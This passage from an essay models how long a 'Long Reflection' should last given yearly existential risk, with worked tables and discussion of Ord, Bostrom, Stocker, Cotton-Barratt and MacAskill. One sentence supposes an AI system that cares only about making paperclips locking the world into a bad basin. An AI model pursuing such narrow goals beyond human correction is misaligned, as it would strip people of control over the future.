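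A small change in L could reverse that result, and people's choice of L would depend on their moral views. In the article that MichaelA excerpts, Gloor distinguishes downside-focused views, which in practice give priority to preventing bad outcomes, from upside-focused views, which give great weight to how good the future could be. Someone with a downside-focused view would probably set L far above 1, because a lasting tyranny could cause more suffering than extinction. Someone with an upside-focused view might set it close to 0, because both outcomes lose nearly everything worth having. If L is 0.1 and the agreement faces only ordinary failures, the threshold is about 26 per cent, so a singleton with a 34 per cent chance would be worth the risk. People would have to resolve this disagreement before choosing a route, though it is one of the questions they hoped the reflection would answer.

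## Whether a shorter or partial reflection needs less

An agreement with a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 has only a 37 per cent chance of protecting a reflection for a thousand years, but about a 90 per cent chance of protecting it for a hundred. The feasibility argument assumes a fixed length and derives how low the risk must be. People who can't get the risk that low could instead ask how long a reflection they could protect at the risk they can achieve.

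### When to stop

Each year of reflection improves the choice humanity will eventually make, but it also brings another year's risk of losing the chance to make it. Let V(t) be the value of acting in year t, as a share of the best possible outcome, and let V′(t) be its yearly growth. As before, h is the yearly risk. Let d be the share of the future that humanity loses with each year of delay. When h and d are small, a plan to act in year t has an expected value of about V(t)e^(−(h + d)t). This is highest when:

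V′(t)/V(t) = h + d

People should therefore continue reflecting as long as the proportional yearly gain in V is greater than the yearly risk plus the loss from delay. If another year would raise V from 0.50 to 0.51, the gain is 2 per cent, and the year is worthwhile if the risk and the loss from delay total less than 2 per cent.

As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that V(t) = 1 − 0.9e^(−t/200). Humanity would get 10 per cent of the best outcome by acting at once, and each 140 years or so of reflection would halve the remaining shortfall. Suppose also that failure is worth 0 and that delay itself loses no value.

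| Yearly risk | Best length | Chance of lasting that long | Share of best outcome by then | Expected value | Expected value of a 1,000-year reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 years | 55% | 33% | 18% | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 550 | 240 years | 64% | 73% | 47% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 340 years | 71% | 83% | 59% | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,200 years | 99% | 99.8% | 98.6% | 98.4% |

So a thousand-year reflection needs near-zero risk, but a shorter one can be worthwhile at higher risk. On these figures, a thousand years is the best length only if the yearly risk is about 1 in 33,000. At 1 per cent a year, a reflection that long would be almost hopeless, but a 60-year one would still raise the expected value from 10 to 18 per cent. Acting at once would be best only if the yearly risk were above 4.5 per cent.

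A reflection can be worth the risk even if it is not safe. At a yearly risk of 1 per cent, the 60-year reflection would fail 45 per cent of the time. If people accepted a total risk of only 10 per cent, they could reflect for about ten years at that yearly rate, or about 58 years at 1 in 550, Ord's estimate of present risk. A reflection of two generations might therefore need no better coordination than exists today, although Ord's estimate may leave out some acts that would end the reflection.

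The best length is sensitive to the invented figures for how fast people learn and how bad failure would be. If people learned five times more slowly, the best length would rise from 340 to about 590 years at a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, but at 1 per cent they would do best not to reflect at all. If failure usually meant a tyranny as bad as the best outcome is good, the best length at 0.1 per cent would fall to about 200 years. If failure only meant that somebody acted early on today's values, people would lose nothing by trying, since acting at once would give the same result.

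The rule also assumes that the risk ends when people act. Suppose that nuclear war will threaten humanity for the next 500 years whether or not anyone leaves the solar system. That danger lowers the value of acting in year 50 and in year 300 by the same proportion, so it gives no reason to hurry. Only dangers that people could escape by ending the reflection, such as the risk that somebody launches a probe without permission, count against waiting. If Thorstad is right that space settlements would give little protection for a long time, much of Ord's one-in-six risk doesn't belong in the rule, although the reflection would still have to survive it.

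In practice, nobody could measure V(t). Participants could record how much their conclusions had changed over the past few decades, but a lack of change might only mean that the society had stopped listening to critics. Progress might also be uneven. A century with no new ideas could come just before a breakthrough, so people who looked only at the next year's gain might stop too early.

### What delay costs

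The affectable universe is everything that a signal sent from Earth today could ever reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts it at about 20 billion galaxies and calculates that it shrinks by about one part in 5 billion each year as space expands. That is a loss of three galaxies a year, or thousands of stars every second, but a tiny proportion of the total. A delay of a million years would put about 0.02 per cent of the galaxies out of reach, and a delay of a billion years about 20 per cent.

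The loss from a thousand years of delay would be about one part in 5 million. Even a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 is 50,000 times as large as Ord's figure for the yearly loss from delay. Adding that loss to the illustration would end the 1,200-year reflection about a day and a half earlier. With no risk at all, the loss would end the reflection after about 3,400 years, when people would have almost nothing left to learn.

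Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, measures the loss from delay in potential lives. If people used the stars of the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, to power computers running simulated minds, each century of delay would mean about 10^38 fewer lives. Even if everyone had a biological body, the loss would be more than ten trillion potential lives a second. Bostrom still concludes that someone who wants as many good lives as possible should put safety before speed. Because galaxies last for billions of years, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of over 10 million years. At that rate, a thousand-year delay is no worse than a one in a million risk of losing everything.

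Ord makes the same comparison for a one-year delay, which is worthwhile if it improves humanity's chance of surviving until departure, or the quality of what humanity then achieves in each galaxy, by one part in 5 billion. Ord had already used that figure in *The Precipice* (2020) to argue against rushing to settle the stars.

The loss from delay would be greater if another civilisation were expanding towards the same galaxies, and nobody knows whether one is. It would also be much greater for someone who cares mainly about people alive today. Bostrom argues that such a person has to balance safety against speed, because many people alive today may die before they can benefit. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 per cent. If that is the yearly loss from delay, and there is no other risk, the best length in the illustration is about 80 years. It is shorter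 if one allows for today's population growing older. Medicine that stopped ageing would remove most of this loss.

### Letting machines do the thinking

Stocker thinks the best reply to his own criticism is that the reflection needn't be long. All the thinking humans have ever done comes to roughly 10^36 operations, and a planet-sized computer could perform 10^42 a second. MacAskill imagined 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years. If a brain performs about 10^17 operations a second, the figure Bostrom uses, their debate would take about 3 × 10^38 operations. The computer could do that in less than a thousandth of a second. Stocker suggests that with the right program, the computer might find the answers in a few days.

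Others have also come to expect a much shorter reflection. In the *Long Reflection Reading List*, Aldred reports unpublished discussions in which people took seriously the possibility that it could last only weeks, with very fast AI systems doing most of the work. Outsiders can't check the reasoning, so the discussions are mainly evidence that opinions have changed. *For A Deep Reflection* suggests that people assisted by AI might make more progress in a few years than people alone could in a thousand.

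A thousand years may never have been necessary even without such machines. Someone can think the question deserves a thousand years if it needs them without predicting that it will. People could also take on the narrower task of finding a sound procedure for working out what is valuable, which might take decades. Thomas Cederborg found a disastrous flaw in one such procedure, which is a good reason to leave time for checking. A civilisation wise enough to keep itself safe for a millennium would probably have made a lot of moral progress before it started.

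Faster learning helps only if it raises the danger by a smaller factor. Suppose AI lets people learn a hundred times faster while the yearly risk stays at 1 per cent. The best length in the illustration falls from 60 years to about eight, and the expected value rises from 18 to 91 per cent. But the same AI could help someone design a pathogen or a probe. If the danger also grew a hundredfold, people would face a 1 per cent risk about every four days. The best length would be about seven months, and the expected value would be 18 per cent again. If the danger grew only tenfold, the expected value would be 59 per cent. So the gain depends on whether people use AI for philosophy and defence sooner than others use it for weapons.

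Stocker has two replies to the idea of a reflection by computer. The first is that people would have to build the machine, and they might set off towards a dystopia before it was finished, so the problem of deciding too early remains. The second is that a reflection lasting a few days would remove the central stage of Ord's plan, though Stocker thinks Ord would probably be delighted. The second reply is a fair point about the plan, but it gives people who want the answers no reason to reject the computer.

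A very short reflection might not need a treaty. If one developer were three months ahead of its rivals, it could spend three weeks of that lead on reflection. But the developer would choose which questions the machines considered, and nobody could make it accept an unwelcome answer. If it then acted on everyone's behalf, it would be taking the kind of irreversible unilateral action the reflection was meant to prevent.

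People would also have to trust the machines' philosophy. Stocker accepts that more computing power probably produces better pure mathematics but is less sure that it produces better philosophy. The Greek historian Thucydides hoped to write a work that would last for all time, and Stocker thinks he succeeded only because he was responding to the pressures of a particular place and war. If that is true of moral philosophy too, machines that thought for the equivalent of 10,000 years without living through anything might miss much of what people learn from experience.

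The table shows how confident people would need to be in a fast answer before acting on it. Suppose a machine's answer is worth 1 if right and 0 if wrong. People who could instead reflect for themselves at a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 should act on the answer only if they are more than 98.6 per cent sure of it. That threshold falls to 59 per cent at a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, and to 18 per cent at 1 per cent. People in the most danger therefore have the strongest reason to accept an unchecked answer, and they may also be the easiest to mislead.

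Checking the answer could take much of the time the machines had saved. If the full argument filled a thousand books, someone who read one a week would need about 19 years. A team could divide the books, but then no one would have followed the whole argument. A society that refused to act on reasons it didn't understand might therefore still need decades.

A reflection by machine largely does not depend on the second premise, that the yearly risk must be close to zero. Three weeks of reflection would stay within a 10 per cent limit on total risk even at a yearly risk of 84 per cent, so today's weak coordination might be enough. The fifth premise still applies in a new form, because the machines would need sound moral judgement and their owners suitable values before anyone had reflected for long.

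### Reflecting while acting

Humanity might also reflect without setting aside a separate period for it. In *Beyond Maxipok* (2024), the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt says reflection could continue into the deep future and deal with new questions as they arise. He wants the world to reach what he calls the basin of good reflective governance. A basin is a set of conditions, such as extinction, that the world tends not to leave once it enters them. Cotton-Barratt thinks good decision-making could also be a basin, since people who decide well would take care to leave their successors at least as able to decide well.

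If he is right, the yearly risk would tend to fall over time. If it started at 0.1 per cent and halved every century, humanity would have about an 82 per cent chance of lasting indefinitely, so the risk would not need to be close to zero from the start.

Cotton-Barratt's intuition is that the basin is not "vanishingly narrow", but he doesn't claim to have shown that it is easy to reach. He also warns of other basins, in which a dictatorship or an AI system that cared only about making paperclips might think carefully for ever and still miss what is valuable. A later post, *Owen Cotton-Barratt's Quick takes*, describes the situation as a sort of race to put a good process in charge before a bad one.

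He advises against committing to a particular design yet, because nobody knows everything a good process needs. He worries more about omitting something than including too much, since people who reflect well could later discard what they didn't need. For now he would encourage truth-seeking, cooperation and sincerity, which should help under almost any design. This is sensible advice, but it would do little to stop a determined rival in the meantime.

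Good reflective governance avoids the fixed length T in the first premise. It also softens the fifth premise, because the founders need only be good enough to improve. The third premise still applies, because however wise a government becomes, it can't protect the future from a company or state that it has no power to stop. It would still need a strong agreement or a singleton.

MacAskill's viatopia is broader still. In Forethought's essay on the idea, he contrasts it with utopianism, which aims at a fixed picture of the ideal society, and with "protopianism", which deals with urgent problems one at a time. He rejects utopianism because past utopias now look dystopian, and protopianism because he thinks it would give people no way to choose between many huge problems that arrived together. People aiming for viatopia are like people lost in the wilderness, who can tell that they should climb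 to higher ground before they know where they are going.

The essay borrows John Rawls's idea of primary goods, which are things a rational person wants whatever else they want. MacAskill suggests that for a society these might include wealth, scientific knowledge and the ability to avoid war. He would add arrangements that keep many futures possible and help better arguments win. None of this requires a pause of any set length or a ban on leaving the solar system, so viatopia also avoids the fixed period in the first premise.

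This halfway stage doesn't avoid the second premise so easily, because society would still have to be safe and stable while it lasted. How safe and how stable depends on the stage's length, which he leaves open. If it lasted a thousand years, the survival formula would apply just as it does to the Long Reflection. The stage may be easier to achieve, but nobody can tell until somebody describes it in more detail.

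In an interview with Wiblin (2026), MacAskill compared the approach to the American Constitutional Convention, which settled on a process that left room for experiment without fixing an outcome. Some people who worry about existential risk favor the fourth premise's solution, in which one powerful actor guides humanity through the danger. MacAskill considers this view reasonable but mistaken, because he thinks any single actor probably has the wrong moral views, even after reflection, and a person with total power would no longer have equals to challenge their ideas.

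MacAskill would prefer several democracies to share control of the most powerful AI. If each of five countries had an independent 20 per cent chance of becoming authoritarian, the chance that a majority did would be about 6 per cent, and the chance that all five did would be 0.03 per cent. The chance that at least one did would be 67 per cent, so the others would have to be able to restrain it. When Wiblin suggested that a joint project which shut down its competitors might itself lead to a power grab, MacAskill agreed that there was "a huge tension".

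### Taking reversible steps first

People could also begin with steps they could undo, such as mining asteroids and building settlements inside the solar system, while sending nothing to other stars. Settlements with different laws would give philosophers evidence that debate alone could not. If this doubled the speed of learning in the illustration, at a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent the best length would fall from 340 to about 230 years, and the expected value would rise from 59 to 72 per cent.

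Early benefits would also make it easier to wait. In the game with five powers, each had to be about 83 per cent confident that all the others would wait. If the early steps gave every power that kept the rules a fifth of what it could gain by breaking them, whatever the others did, each would need only 67 per cent confidence.

This proposal does not completely avoid any of the five premises. People would still postpone the irreversible acts, and the limit on yearly risk would apply to those acts for as long as they were postponed. But fewer people would have a reason to break the rules, which makes the third premise less of an obstacle. The disadvantage is that every new settlement with its own factories is another place where someone could build a probe.

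It is also hard to say where the reversible steps end. In the *Long Reflection Reading List*, Aldred thinks humanity should perhaps start expanding before the reflection ends, but he found almost nothing written about how an institution could govern members light years apart. Ord expects a civilisation spread over many galaxies to have trouble keeping its outposts' goals in harmony, and warns that a war or a harmful ideology could spread from one outpost to others. Even if settlers had only reached the nearest stars, four light years away, they could launch probes of their own without anyone on Earth knowing for four years, and an order to stop would take at least another four to arrive.
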